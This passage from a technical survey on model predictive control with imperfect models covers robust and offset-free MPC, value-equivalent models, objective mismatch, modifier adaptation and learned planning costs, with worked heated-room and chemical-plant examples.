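*Robust MPC* uses a bound on the model error, supplied by the engineer, and plans so that the plant stays within its limits for any error within that bound. Suppose a room is at 18 °C, the target is 21 °C, the temperature must never exceed 22 °C, and a unit of heat adds between 0.5 and 1.5 °C. The controller may then deliver at most 4/1.5, or about 2.67 units. If the true effect is 1 °C per unit, the room warms to 20.67 °C, although 3 units would have reached the target at once. That shortfall is small compared with the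 benefit of guaranteeing the limit. But the guarantee fails if the true effect is outside the assumed range. At 2 °C per unit, the same dose heats the room to 23.3 °C. Assuming a wider range would be safer, but the room would warm more slowly.

Ordinary MPC also tolerates some model error, as in case A of the heated room. Earlier theory guaranteed only that the plant would end up near its target, at a distance that grows with the model error. In *Beyond inherent robustness*, Kuntz and Rawlings (2024) prove that the plant reaches the target exactly if it can rest there despite the mismatch, as the room that loses no heat can. Moldenhauer and colleagues, whose similar result appeared in the first section, point to a learning method that can make the mismatch as small as their proof requires for sufficiently smooth plants, given enough data from the relevant region. The guarantee does not apply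 outside that region.

The leaky room cannot rest at 21 °C without heat, so the controller in case A settles at 20 °C. *Offset-free MPC* removes this steady error without repairing the model. It adds a correction d to each prediction and updates it from the residual:

new d = old d + κ(observed − predicted)

The constant κ is at most 1, and a smaller value filters out more of the sensor noise. In the leaky room example, each unit of heat still adds 2 °C in the model, so the controller sets u = (21 − temperature − d)/2. The table starts with the room at its settled temperature and uses κ = 1.

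| Step | Start (°C) | d | Heat u | Predicted (°C) | Observed (°C) | New d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 21 | 20 | −1 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 1 | 21 | 20.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 20.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 21 | 21 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 21 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 21 | 21.25 | −1.25 |
| 5 | 21.25 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 21 | 21.25 | −1 |

The swings then die away, and the room settles at exactly 21 °C with d at −1. Half of that correction offsets the leak, and the other half offsets the model's overestimate of the heater's effect at half a unit of heat. The controller doesn't estimate the two errors separately, so the correction is right only for that amount of heat. If someone raised the target to 25 °C, the controller would deliver 2.5 units, which its model predicts would reach the target in one step, but the room would reach only 23 °C.

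Engineers have used such corrections for decades. Kuntz and colleagues restate the classic conditions for zero offset: the loop must be stable, no limit may be active once the plant has settled, there must be as many corrections as measurements, and the controller must be able to infer every correction from its data. A heater already running at full power, for example, cannot remove an offset. The classic theory assumed stability. In *Offset-free model predictive control*, Kuntz and Rawlings (2024) gave the first general proof of stability for nonlinear plants, for sufficiently small model errors. *Offset-free Nonlinear MPC with Koopman-based Surrogate Models* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to models learned from data, which without it generally bring the plant only close to its target.

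The correction also has to enter the model in the right place. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden, 2026) adds it to the sensor reading instead of the temperature itself, in a controller that predicts directly from recorded trajectories. This method is simple but fails if the model preserves deviations indefinitely. In a room that loses no heat, for example, the controller can never distinguish a true temperature of 20 °C with a sensor that reads 1 °C too high from a true temperature of 21 °C with a perfect sensor. In the paper's simulated chemical reactor, the method left an offset when the model preserved deviations in the liquid level. Changing one number in the model so that these deviations slowly faded removed the offset, even though the plant was the same.

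A constant correction works for a constant disturbance, but if the leak varies with the outdoor temperature through the day, the estimate always lags behind it. *Robust IMMPC* (2026) handles ramps and regular oscillations by building their pattern into the controller, which requires the engineer to know the pattern. *Learning disturbance models for offset-free reference tracking* (2023) replaces the constant with a function learned as the system runs, so that the controller can follow a moving target.

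### Asking people which prediction is realistic

Sometimes the missing data are important but too dangerous to collect. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving. They propose using people's knowledge of physics instead of collecting such data. A person who could not demonstrate the right way to drive a robot can still see that a box should not pass through a wall.

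In their method, a person compares two imagined trajectories and picks the more physically realistic one. Let ℓ(A) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to trajectory A. Training treats the model as predicting the person's answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Suppose an agent walks into a wall, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through it and 0.3 to stopping. The formula predicts that a person comparing the two outcomes will choose stopping with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. If the person chooses stopping, training raises its probability relative to passing through. Researchers more often use such comparisons to learn rewards, but here the same mathematics is used to adjust the dynamics model.

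The wording of the question is crucial. In one example, two imagined routes lead to the same goal, one in seven steps and the other in three by passing through a wall. Someone asked which route does the task better may well choose the shorter one, and so reward the model's hallucination, but should reject that route if asked which is more realistic.

Each answer carries little information because it only ranks two predictions, whereas a recorded transition gives the whole next state. In four small puzzle games, a model trained from scratch needed about a million labels to match or beat one trained on a thousand recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a model already trained on recorded data and collects labels where the predictions of an ensemble of three copies differ most. The table gives the percentage of transitions each model predicted correctly in mazes of different sizes,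 before and after training on 1,600 labels.

| Maze | Before | Labels spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10×10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15×15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20×20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the labels themselves, and targeting them added less in the larger mazes. Targeting mattered more in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where evenly spread labels made the original model worse, apparently by overwriting what it had already learned, while RENEW improved it.

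These results show that comparisons can correct a dynamics model, but not yet that people can supply the comparisons. A program that knew the true rules labeled every comparison without mistakes, and each comparison covered a single step. The experiments also measured prediction accuracy, not whether a planner then chose better actions. In two tasks with continuous motion, when each query compared two candidates, targeting queries where the model copies disagreed usually did worse than spreading them evenly, because disagreement was a less reliable sign of error there. People would probably also struggle to judge small errors in speed or friction, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim only at obvious violations.

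None of these methods receives information about the intended objective. Ross and Bagnell's loop treats the cost function as fixed. In case B of the heated room, where the target was wrong, a disturbance estimate would stay at zero. The agent in RENEW would learn from human answers only whether a wall is solid, not whether anyone wants it to reach the other side.

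## Why can a model that predicts well still lead to bad decisions?

Most methods in the previous section judge a dynamics model by how well it predicts. But a planner uses the predictions only to compare actions, and a model can predict well on average yet still rank actions incorrectly. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem *objective mismatch*. The standard procedure fits the model by maximum likelihood and then searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. The first step does not use the reward, so training does not distinguish errors that would change the chosen action from those that would not.

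Objective mismatch differs from objective misspecification. In objective mismatch, the faulty objective is the model's training loss, and the specified reward may be exactly what people want. The result is a kind of model error, and training the model differently can reduce it. Case B of the heated room, where someone set the target to 24 °C, has no objective mismatch because the model predicts every outcome exactly.

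### Likelihood and reward

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole (cartpole) and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot (half-cheetah). For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to a set of recorded transitions with the reward a planner earned using it. The correlations below would all be close to 1 if better prediction reliably meant better control.

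| Transitions used to score the model | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs of the learning controller | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from across the state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

In one experiment, researchers took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model can predict as well as a good one, differ from it only slightly, and still lead to much worse control. It doesn't show that ordinary training tends to produce such models.

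*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in models that plan from images. Three copies of a model trained on the block-pushing task PushT had prediction losses within about 8% of each other on held-out data, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all the runs on two tasks, the rank correlation between loss and success was 0.024. That figure is very uncertain because there were only three runs per setting and one weak run accounts for part of the spread.

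Their explanation starts from a short theorem. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u and D̂(u) its predicted cost. If û is the plan with the lowest predicted cost and u\* is the truly best plan, then

D(û) − D(u\*) ≤ 2 · max |D̂(u) − D(u)|

where the maximum is over all the plans the planner considers. The factor of two arises as it did for the simulation lemma. A low average error on the training data does not limit this gap, because some of the plans lead to states outside the data. A measure of accuracy on the states reached by the planner's own candidates had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success.

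For models that predict their own learned features, low prediction error can be a sign of failure. If a network turns every image into nearly the same features, those features are easy to predict but useless for planning. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that prevents this, the prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, and the success rate fell on every task.

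### False optima in a chemical plant

*A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026) gives an industrial example, using a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. The controller chooses the most profitable steady settings for three feed rates, the share of gas to recycle, and the reactor temperature. A search from many starting points found only one optimum in the simulated plant.

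Two kinds of model learned to predict the chemical concentrations leaving the reactor. The *structured* model keeps the known mass balances and uses neural networks only for the rates of the two reactions. The *black-box* model learns all of the reactor's dynamics from data. The training data covered the whole range of settings the optimiser could choose, so neither model had to extrapolate.

On held-out data, the typical error was about 2% of the mean concentration for the structured model and 5% for the black-box model. Twenty copies of each model, trained from different random starting points, made almost the same predictions, so an engineer checking for disagreement between copies would have seen no sign of a problem.

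Dake and colleagues then found the settings that maximised each copy's predicted profit and tried them in the simulated plant. Settings from the worst of the structured models lost just over 30% of the achievable profit, and those from the worst black-box model lost more than 50%. The models had many false optima, which are settings that had a higher predicted profit than any similar settings but were far from the plant's real optimum.

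The close fit did not prevent bad decisions, partly because the sensors measured concentrations, which show the reaction rates only indirectly. Quite different rates can produce nearly the same concentrations over the recorded runs. Comparing the structured models' rates with the true rates revealed clear errors, but a real plant would not normally measure the true rates. Networks trained directly on the true rates recovered the optimum with negligible loss.

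Another reason is that an optimiser follows slopes, and a small error in the predicted value can come with a large error in its slope. Suppose the real profit is 100 − x², and a model adds a ripple of sin(4πx) to it. The prediction is never off by more than 1, but the ripple's slope reaches about 12.6, which is steeper than the real profit curve everywhere between x = −6.3 and x = 6.3. A solver that starts at x = 8 and climbs will stop on a ripple near x = 6, where the real profit is only 64. Part of this loss is planner error, because a search of the whole range would have found a higher peak near x = 0, but the same solver would have reached the maximum if it had climbed the real profit curve.

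The training algorithm added to the problem. Dake and colleagues started some structured models from the weights that had recovered the optimum, then trained them on noise-free concentrations. Adam, a standard algorithm that takes many small and somewhat random steps, moved the weights away from their starting values, and a second algorithm only partly reversed this. These models seldom found the real optimum again. A smaller step size reduced the drift, but this is useful only if the right weights are already known.

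The data were good enough, since a model with the correct form of rate equation and nine unknown parameters lost only 1.3% of the profit when fitted to about 0.25% of the data with 1% sensor noise. In this plant, knowing the form of the chemistry helped far more than extra data. The study covers one simulated process and the main losses it reports are worst cases, but they occurred under conditions more favourable than those in most real plants.

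### Which errors matter

A planner can tolerate large errors about bad plans. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, worked out how large. Let c₁ be the true cost of the best plan, cᵢ the true cost of plan i, and ĉᵢ its predicted cost. The planner will choose a plan within ε of the best if

- |ĉ₁ − c₁| < ε, and
- |ĉᵢ − cᵢ| < cᵢ − c₁ − ε for every plan that is more than ε worse than the best.

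If the best plan has a cost of 10 and ε is 1, the predictions for that plan and for a plan with a cost of 12 must each be off by less than 1. The prediction for a plan with a cost of 50 can be off by almost 39. Nair and colleagues tested this in a simple navigation task with 100 candidate plans. Adding noise to the model's predictions for the ten best plans greatly reduced success, while adding it to any other group of ten made little difference.

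Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, turned the same idea into a measure called *decision-relevant prediction error*. Their test environment is a small grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them matter, such as the agent's position and whether it is carrying the key, and the other six describe distractions, such as an object that wanders at random. The measure is the average over the predicted steps of

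Σⱼ wⱼ(ŝⱼ − sⱼ)²

where sⱼ is the true value of the j-th number and ŝⱼ is its predicted value. The weight wⱼ reflects how much the best achievable reward changes when that number changes, so it is zero for the distractions.

Wang and colleagues compared 55 models, including 48 made by adding noise to the true dynamics. Two of the noisy models had almost identical total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner succeeded in 97% of trials with the first, whose noise affected only the distractions, and in 37% with the second, whose noise mainly affected the numbers that mattered for the decision. Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error.

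Much of that contrast comes from the design, because the planner never uses the six distractions. The other seven models were neural networks trained on data, and neither measure ranked them correctly. Both correlations were +0.43, which has the wrong sign, although seven models are too few to show much. An average can also hide a rare event that decides the outcome. One network's training data had few examples of the agent picking up the key, so the network failed to predict that the agent would then be carrying it. Its average errors were small, but the planner could not find a way through the door and never succeeded.

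The measure also requires someone to know which parts of the state matter. A rough list was enough in this grid, but estimating the weights from data did not work.

### Training a model for its decisions

The proposed solution is to account for the decision when training the model. Lambert and colleagues tried this by giving more weight to transitions near an expert's trajectory. The weighting helped the cartpole controller learn from small datasets, but the method requires a good trajectory in advance, and training on data too close to that trajectory made the controller fragile.

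*Value-aware* training instead penalises errors in the predicted value of the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a precise form. Planning algorithms based on values repeatedly calculate the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state, policy π chooses the action a, and s′ is the next state. T_π is called the *Bellman operator*. Let T̃_π be the same calculation using the model's rewards and transitions. The model is *value equivalent* to the real environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

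T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

The training loss adds up the differences between the values that the functions in 𝒱 give to the predicted next state and to the true one. The model can therefore predict the wrong next state without increasing the loss, as long as every function in 𝒱 gives both states the same value.

Adding policies or functions to the two sets leaves fewer models that qualify as value-equivalent. If the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model does. Grimm and colleagues also prove that fitting by maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because likelihood spreads the model's limited capacity over everything in the data. In their experiments on three small tasks, value-equivalent training led to better policies than maximum likelihood, especially when the model had little capacity. They suggest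 that value equivalence explains MuZero's success.

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, asked exactly what a model must get right for the planner to choose the best actions. Let V\* be the value of each state under the best policy in the real environment. It is sufficient that

E[V\*(real next state)] − E[V\*(predicted next state)] = Δ

for every state and action, where Δ is a constant. A constant error raises or lowers the scores of all the actions equally, so it leaves the best action unchanged. The necessary condition is looser and in essence requires only that the best action be the same in the model as in reality.

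Their battery example shows how a model can be exactly right on average and still lead to bad decisions. A controller buys energy at a price of 2, sells it at 1, and pays a heavy penalty if the charge leaves the range from empty to full. Local use and production randomly shift the charge by up to 5% of capacity in either direction. The best-fitting average model ignores these shifts because they cancel out, so selling until the battery is exactly empty looks safe in that model. But about half of the shifts would then take the charge below empty and incur the penalty. A model that predicted a lower charge than the true average near empty would lead to better decisions, because its single prediction would account for the penalty.

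Ordinary fitting is enough for many control problems. It gives optimal decisions when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. When the controller tracks a fixed target, as in the heated room, fitting is also close to optimal near that target if the dynamics are smooth and the plant settles into a narrow range of states. The same holds for smooth economic problems if the most profitable operation settles into such a range. The battery does not settle, because its best policy uses much of the charge range and often runs into the lower limit. These results assume that the model gets the average right, and the vinyl acetate networks did not get it close enough.

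Solving the conditions directly is rarely practical, since V\* is usually unknown. Anand and colleagues instead fit a model as usual, then adjust it by reinforcement learning. In a simulated Norwegian house with four heat pumps, this improved a combined measure of electricity cost and comfort by about 9%. Other attempts to train models for decisions have been less successful. Min and colleagues compared six training objectives in 72 runs. Some objectives improved predictions of how the outcomes of different actions differ, but none produced a confirmed gain in task success over the same amount of ordinary training.

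### When the specified objective is wrong

Value-aware training uses value functions from the specified objective, so a value-equivalent model, by definition, only has to be accurate for that objective. As with MuZero, the model may lack information needed to plan for a corrected objective.

The heated room gives an extreme example. Suppose that the device can heat or cool by any amount and that someone has set the target to 24 °C. The controller can always reach the target in one step, so the best achievable value from temperature T is −|T − 24|. Now take a "mirror" model that places every outcome on the wrong side of 24 °C. When the room would really reach 21 °C, the model predicts 27 °C. Both temperatures are 3 °C from the target, so both have a value of −3, and the model is value equivalent for every policy and this value function. Starting from 18 °C, the controller behaves as follows:

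| Target (°C) | Heat chosen | Predicted (°C) | Real (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 21 | 9 | 21 | 27 |

With the original target, the controller acts perfectly and its prediction is correct. When someone corrects the target to 21 °C, the room becomes hotter. Replanning does not help, because at 27 °C the model predicts that doing nothing will bring the room to 21 °C.

Ordinary fitting would reject the mirror model as soon as the log included any outcome other than 24 °C, and training is unlikely to produce such a perfect mirror by chance. But the model has zero value-equivalence loss for this value function, so that loss doesn't rule it out. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up paper, presents the freedom to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task as a benefit, which it is as long as the task stays the same.

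Wang and colleagues added a second task to their grid, in which a previously irrelevant colour showed which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. With a model that had noise on the colour, success fell from 97% on the first task to 82% on the second. With similar noise on a number irrelevant to both tasks, success stayed at 97%. Discarding information can also hurt performance on the original task. A network trained to predict only the six relevant numbers succeeded in 4% of trials on that task, compared with 75% for one trained on all twelve, because its predictions drifted away from the states it had seen in training.

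This is indirect evidence, since Wang and colleagues added the noise to the colour themselves. A direct test would be to train a value-equivalent model for a wrong objective, correct the objective, and then compare the model with an ordinary one. The finding that MuZero's model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly supports the same conclusion, because a corrected objective usually calls for a different policy.

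The mirror model's error is still a model error, so engineers can use recorded transitions to repair it once the target is corrected. Those who use value-aware training therefore have good reason to keep the raw data, including measurements the current objective ignores, and perhaps an ordinary fitted model too.

Designers can also train the model for several possible objectives at once. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that is value equivalent for a set of functions is also value equivalent for every weighted sum of them. In the room example, adding the function −|T − 21| to the set would rule out the mirror model. But each new function uses some of the capacity that value-aware training was meant to save, and the designers have to think of the right objectives in advance.

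Nair and colleagues make the goal an input to the model, so that one model can be used for many goals, including some it was not trained on. Each goal is an image of the desired final state. That format could accommodate a corrected target temperature, but not a limit on how dry the air may become along the way.

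## Can changing the cost make up for a wrong model?

Value-aware training changes a model to suit the objective. Engineers can instead leave a wrong model as it is and change the planning cost until the controller acts well. Under certain conditions, the controller then picks the best action in every state, even though the model's predictions are still wrong. The idea began in chemical engineering, where refitting a model can take a plant to the wrong operating point and keep it there.

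### Refitting a model of the wrong form

Many chemical plants use *real-time optimisation*. Every few hours or days, a computer works out the most profitable steady settings, and lower-level controllers hold the plant at them. In the usual two-step procedure, engineers refit the model's parameters to the latest measurements, then compute the best settings for the refitted model. They apply those settings, measure again and repeat.

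Suppose a plant running at feed rate u makes 6u − u² units of product, each worth 1, and costs u² to run. Its profit is 6u − 2u², which peaks at 4.5 when u = 1.5. The engineers model output as proportional to feed, θu, and refit θ after every run. The model predicts a profit of θu − u², which is highest at u = θ/2. If they start at u = 1, the plant makes 5 units, θ becomes 5, and the next setting is 2.5. The following settings are 1.75 and 2.125, and the sequence converges to 2. At u = 2 the model correctly predicts an output of 8 units, so refitting no longer changes θ, and the plant stays at a profit of 4 instead of the possible 4.5.

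At u = 2, the model gives the correct output but the wrong slope. Its slope is 4 units of product per unit of feed, while the plant's is 2.

Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016), in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, describe a criterion that the process engineers Forbes and Marlin proposed in the 1990s. A model is *adequate* for an optimisation procedure if the procedure, started at the plant's true optimum, stays there. The proportional model is not adequate. At the true optimum, u = 1.5, the plant makes 6.75 units, so refitting gives θ = 4.5 and the procedure moves to u = 2.25. The fault is in the form of the model, as it was for the room model without a leak. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) still gives this as the reason updating parameters cannot guarantee the plant's optimum.

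Mandur and Budman (2015), in *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch*, show how much model error can reduce the yield of a simulated penicillin process. Their model leaves out penicillin's breakdown by water. After each batch, they refit two other parameters and recompute the best starting nutrient concentration. The procedure stops at about 34 grams per litre and yields 445 g of penicillin, while the true optimum is 55 grams per litre and yields 592 g. Above 34 grams per litre, the refitted parameters compensate so poorly for the missing reaction that the predicted slope no longer leads towards the optimum.

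### Correcting the slope

*Modifier adaptation* leaves the model's parameters alone and corrects the slope of its cost. Let Φₚ(u) be the plant's real cost at settings u, and Φ(u) the cost that the model predicts. After running the plant at uₖ, the engineers calculate

λₖ = Φₚ′(uₖ) − Φ′(uₖ)

and find the settings u\* that minimise Φ(u) + λₖu. With several inputs the slopes become gradients and λₖ has one entry per input. To avoid overshooting, the engineers usually move only part of the way:

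uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + K(u\* − uₖ), with K between 0 and 1

In the example, the cost is minus the profit. Suppose the engineers use the proportional model with θ fixed at 4 and start at u = 2, where refitting got stuck. The real cost has a slope of 2 there and the model's cost has a slope of 0, so λ is 2. Adding 2u to the model's cost moves its minimum to 1. If the engineers took the full step (K = 1), the plant would alternate between 1 and 2 forever. With K = 0.5, the plant moves to 1.5, the true optimum, and stays there.

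Marchetti and colleagues show in general that if the procedure settles, the plant satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum at that point. This is because the slope of the modified cost at uₖ, which is the model's slope plus λₖ, equals the plant's slope. If the procedure settles at uₖ and no limit is active, the modified slope is zero there, so the plant's slope is zero too. Limits on quality or pressure need a similar correction to both their level and their slope.

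The result does not guarantee that the procedure will converge, or that the plant will stay within its limits along the way. It also requires the model's cost to have the right curvature, because the correction is linear and changes only the slope. The model is adequate if the modified cost curves upwards in every free direction at the plant's optimum. If it curves downwards in any of them, the optimiser will move away from the optimum even when the slope correction is perfect.

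If a model's cost has zero curvature in some direction at the plant's optimum, its slope and curvature there may not be enough to tell whether the model has a minimum at that point. Marchetti and colleagues take a plant with cost u₁² + u₂² and two models of it, u₁² + u₂⁴ and u₁² − u₂⁴. At the plant's optimum, both models have the correct slope and the same curvature as each other, but only the first has a minimum. One way to avoid the problem is to choose a model whose cost curves upwards everywhere, even if it predicts less well.

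As Dake and colleagues point out, a network that closely matches a plant's measurements can still get the curvature wrong. If the model's profit curve has false ripples and the plant's optimum falls at the bottom of one, correcting the slope will not keep the optimiser there.

The main practical difficulty is measuring the plant's slopes, since the number of experiments grows with the number of inputs and sensor noise corrupts the estimates. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) avoids separate slope measurements by fitting a flexible statistical curve to the gap between plant and model. In the penicillin process, modifier adaptation with K = 0.65 oscillated badly, and smaller values made convergence smoother but slower. Mandur and Budman's own method, which corrects the model's outputs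 as well as its slopes, converged faster. Its final model also predicted the batches well, which matters if operators use the predictions for anything else.

### Why a wrong model can give the best actions

Modifier adaptation looks for one good steady operating point, but an MPC controller needs a good action in every state it might reach. *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) proves that changing the planning cost can also produce these actions, even when the model is wrong.

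V\*(s) is again the best achievable value from state s in the real plant, here written as a cost. Let Q\*(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, so V\*(s) is the smallest value of Q\*(s, a) over all actions. If the wrong model predicts the next state ŝ′, the new cost of each step is

L̂(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γE[V\*(ŝ′)]

and the terminal cost is V\*. The proof shows that the model's errors cancel:

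1. With a horizon of one step, the planner scores action a by L̂(s, a) + γE[V\*(ŝ′)]. The two terms containing the prediction cancel and leave Q\*(s, a), so the planner picks the best real action.
2. With N steps, the cost of each step subtracts the discounted V\* of the next predicted state. Pair that subtraction with the Q\* of the following step. The last subtraction cancels the terminal cost, and the total for the plan is Q\*(s, a₀) + E Σₖ γᵏ[Q\*(ŝₖ, aₖ) − V\*(ŝₖ)], where k runs from 1 to N − 1.
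3. No bracket can be negative, because V\* is the smallest Q\*. A bracket is zero when aₖ is the action that would be best if the plant really were in state ŝₖ.
4. The first term is smallest when a₀ is the best real action in s. The optimal policy therefore minimises every term at once, and the planner's first action is the right one for any horizon.

The predicted states can be badly wrong without affecting the result, because the best action in each of them adds nothing to the total.

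Substituting the definition of Q\* shows what the change consists of. If L is the specified cost and s′ is the real next state,

L̂(s, a) = L(s, a) + γ(E[V\*(s′)] − E[V\*(ŝ′)])

The correction is the discounted error in the model's estimate of the next state's value. It is zero when the model is exact. If it is the same for every state and action, the planner can omit it. Anand and colleagues set this condition for a model used with an unchanged reward, and *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (2024) derives the same condition for MPC.

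The terminal cost can be essential. Gros and Zanon give the example of a plant whose next state is s + a, with a cost of s² + 2a² per step and no discounting. The best action is −s/2. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 2s + a. With the modified cost and V\* at the end of the plan, the planner still chooses −s/2. But in the model, that action makes the state grow by half at every step, so the terminal cost never shrinks to zero, however long the plan is. The usual infinite-horizon solution, which drops the terminal cost and requires the model's state to settle at zero, gives −4s/3 instead. On the real plant, this costs about 2.6 times as much as −s/2.

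### The heater with a compensating target

In case A of the heated room, the model assumes that each unit of heat adds 2 °C when it really adds 1 °C, so the controller delivers half the heat needed to reach 21 °C. An engineer who cannot change the model might raise the target instead. The room needs 3 units to go from 18 °C to 21 °C, and the controller will deliver 3 if the target is 24 °C.

That target is right only at 18 °C. When the room reaches 21 °C, it is still 3 °C below the target of 24 °C, so the controller delivers another 1.5 units. For the controller to deliver the right amount from any temperature x, the target t must satisfy (t − x)/2 = 21 − x, which gives t = 42 − x.

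| Start (°C) | Heat with target 24 | Result (°C) | Target 42 − x (°C) | Heat | Result (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.5 | 19.5 | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| 18 | 3 | 21 | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| 21 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 23 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 19 | −2 | 21 |

The theorem leads to the same target. Let the cost of a step be the squared distance between the next temperature and 21 °C, and let the device heat or cool by any amount. The best policy always reaches 21 °C in one step at no cost, so V\* is zero everywhere and L̂ is just (x + u − 21)². The model predicts x̂ = x + 2u. Writing the cost in terms of that prediction gives

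L̂ = ¼(x̂ − (42 − x))²

which is smallest when the predicted temperature is 42 − x.

The controller now chooses the correct action, but its model still predicts that the room will warm from 18 °C to 24 °C, when it actually reaches 21 °C. If the room must also never exceed 22 °C, a planner that checks this limit against its predictions will reject the correct action. In the theorem, breaking the limit has infinite cost, and the proof requires V\* to be finite in the states that the model predicts under the optimal policy. Gros and Zanon therefore let their method adjust the limits on states as well as the cost. They keep the limits on actions fixed because those don't depend on the model.

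### Learning the planning cost

Nobody can simply look up L̂. It contains Q\*, and anyone who knew Q\* could choose the best action without a planner. Gros and Zanon instead give the planner an adjustable cost and tune it by reinforcement learning. In the version that Zanon, Gros and Bemporad (2019), in *Practical Reinforcement Learning of Stabilizing Economic MPC*, describe, the controller acts, observes the real cost ℓ and the real next state s′, and calculates

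δ = ℓ + γV_θ(s′) − Q_θ(s, a)

where Q_θ and V_θ are the planner's own estimates with its current parameters θ. Suppose the planner expected a total cost of 5, the step really cost 2, and the planner expects a further 4 from the state it reached. With γ = 0.9, δ is 2 + 3.6 − 5, or 0.6. The estimate was too low, and the method changes θ to raise it.

Gros and Zanon tested the approach on a simulated evaporator whose product must stay above a minimum concentration. The feed varied at random, but the model treated it as constant. The tuned controller kept the concentration further above the minimum and cost about 7% less to run than one tuned on the model alone. When the simulated plant matched the model exactly, learning left the controller almost unchanged, as it should. Learning was much slower when it started from a crude cost function, and the parameters had not converged after 100,000 samples.

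These experiments do not isolate the effect of changing the cost, because learning could also adjust part of the model. In a simpler test, learning with the model frozen gave a smaller improvement, mostly from tighter limits. The theorem guarantees that a suitable cost function exists, but it may be too complex for the controller to represent. Even the heater needs a target that varies with temperature, so a controller with one fixed target to tune could not learn it. Gros and Zanon concede that in most realistic cases no setting of the available parameters will match L̂ exactly.

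Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, searched for better planning costs by trial and error. Their simulated car planned 5 steps ahead on tasks lasting 15 or 20. An evolutionary search proposed 85 sets of weights for the planning cost, drove the car with each, and scored the resulting drive with the original cost function. The best weights reduced that original cost in three scenarios:

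| Why the planner did badly | Reduction in original cost |
|---|---|
| The benefit of changing lanes lay beyond the planning horizon | 86% |
| The search got stuck at a poor plan | 24% |
| The planner ignored what it would learn before replanning | 49% |

The model of the car was correct in all three scenarios, so these figures measure how well the new weights made up for the planner's other weaknesses. Jain and colleagues then added a crosswind that the model left out. The search again found better weights, and the car did about as well as it had without the wind. This is direct evidence that changing the planning cost can make up for a model error, though it comes from one simulator and a small disturbance. In the third scenario, weights tuned on fewer than five starting positions often did worse than the original cost when the car started from new positions.

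The weights that the search found do not describe what the designers wanted. In the second scenario, the search lowered the penalty for collisions. This helped the planner find the manoeuvre that the original cost favoured, which was to slow down, let another car pass and merge behind it.

Later work has extended the theory more than it has isolated the effect of changing the cost. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the theorem also covers robust and stochastic MPC and problems with whole-number decisions. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) changes the stage and terminal costs without first identifying the model error, assuming that the error is bounded and the value function is smooth. Practical systems usually tune the model too. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of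 Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) explains that adjustable predictions and limits give learning more ways to reach a good policy. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) likewise learns the model, stage cost and terminal cost together for a walking robot.

Learning only the terminal cost makes up for a short horizon rather than a wrong model. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) uses an approximation of V\* as the terminal cost. In *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), a learned terminal cost cut tracking error by an average of 81% compared with having none, with the same model and horizon. The paper attributes this gain to making up for the short horizon. In the heated room, V\* is zero at every temperature, so even with a perfect terminal cost, the controller would still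 deliver half the heat it should.

### Where the correction comes from

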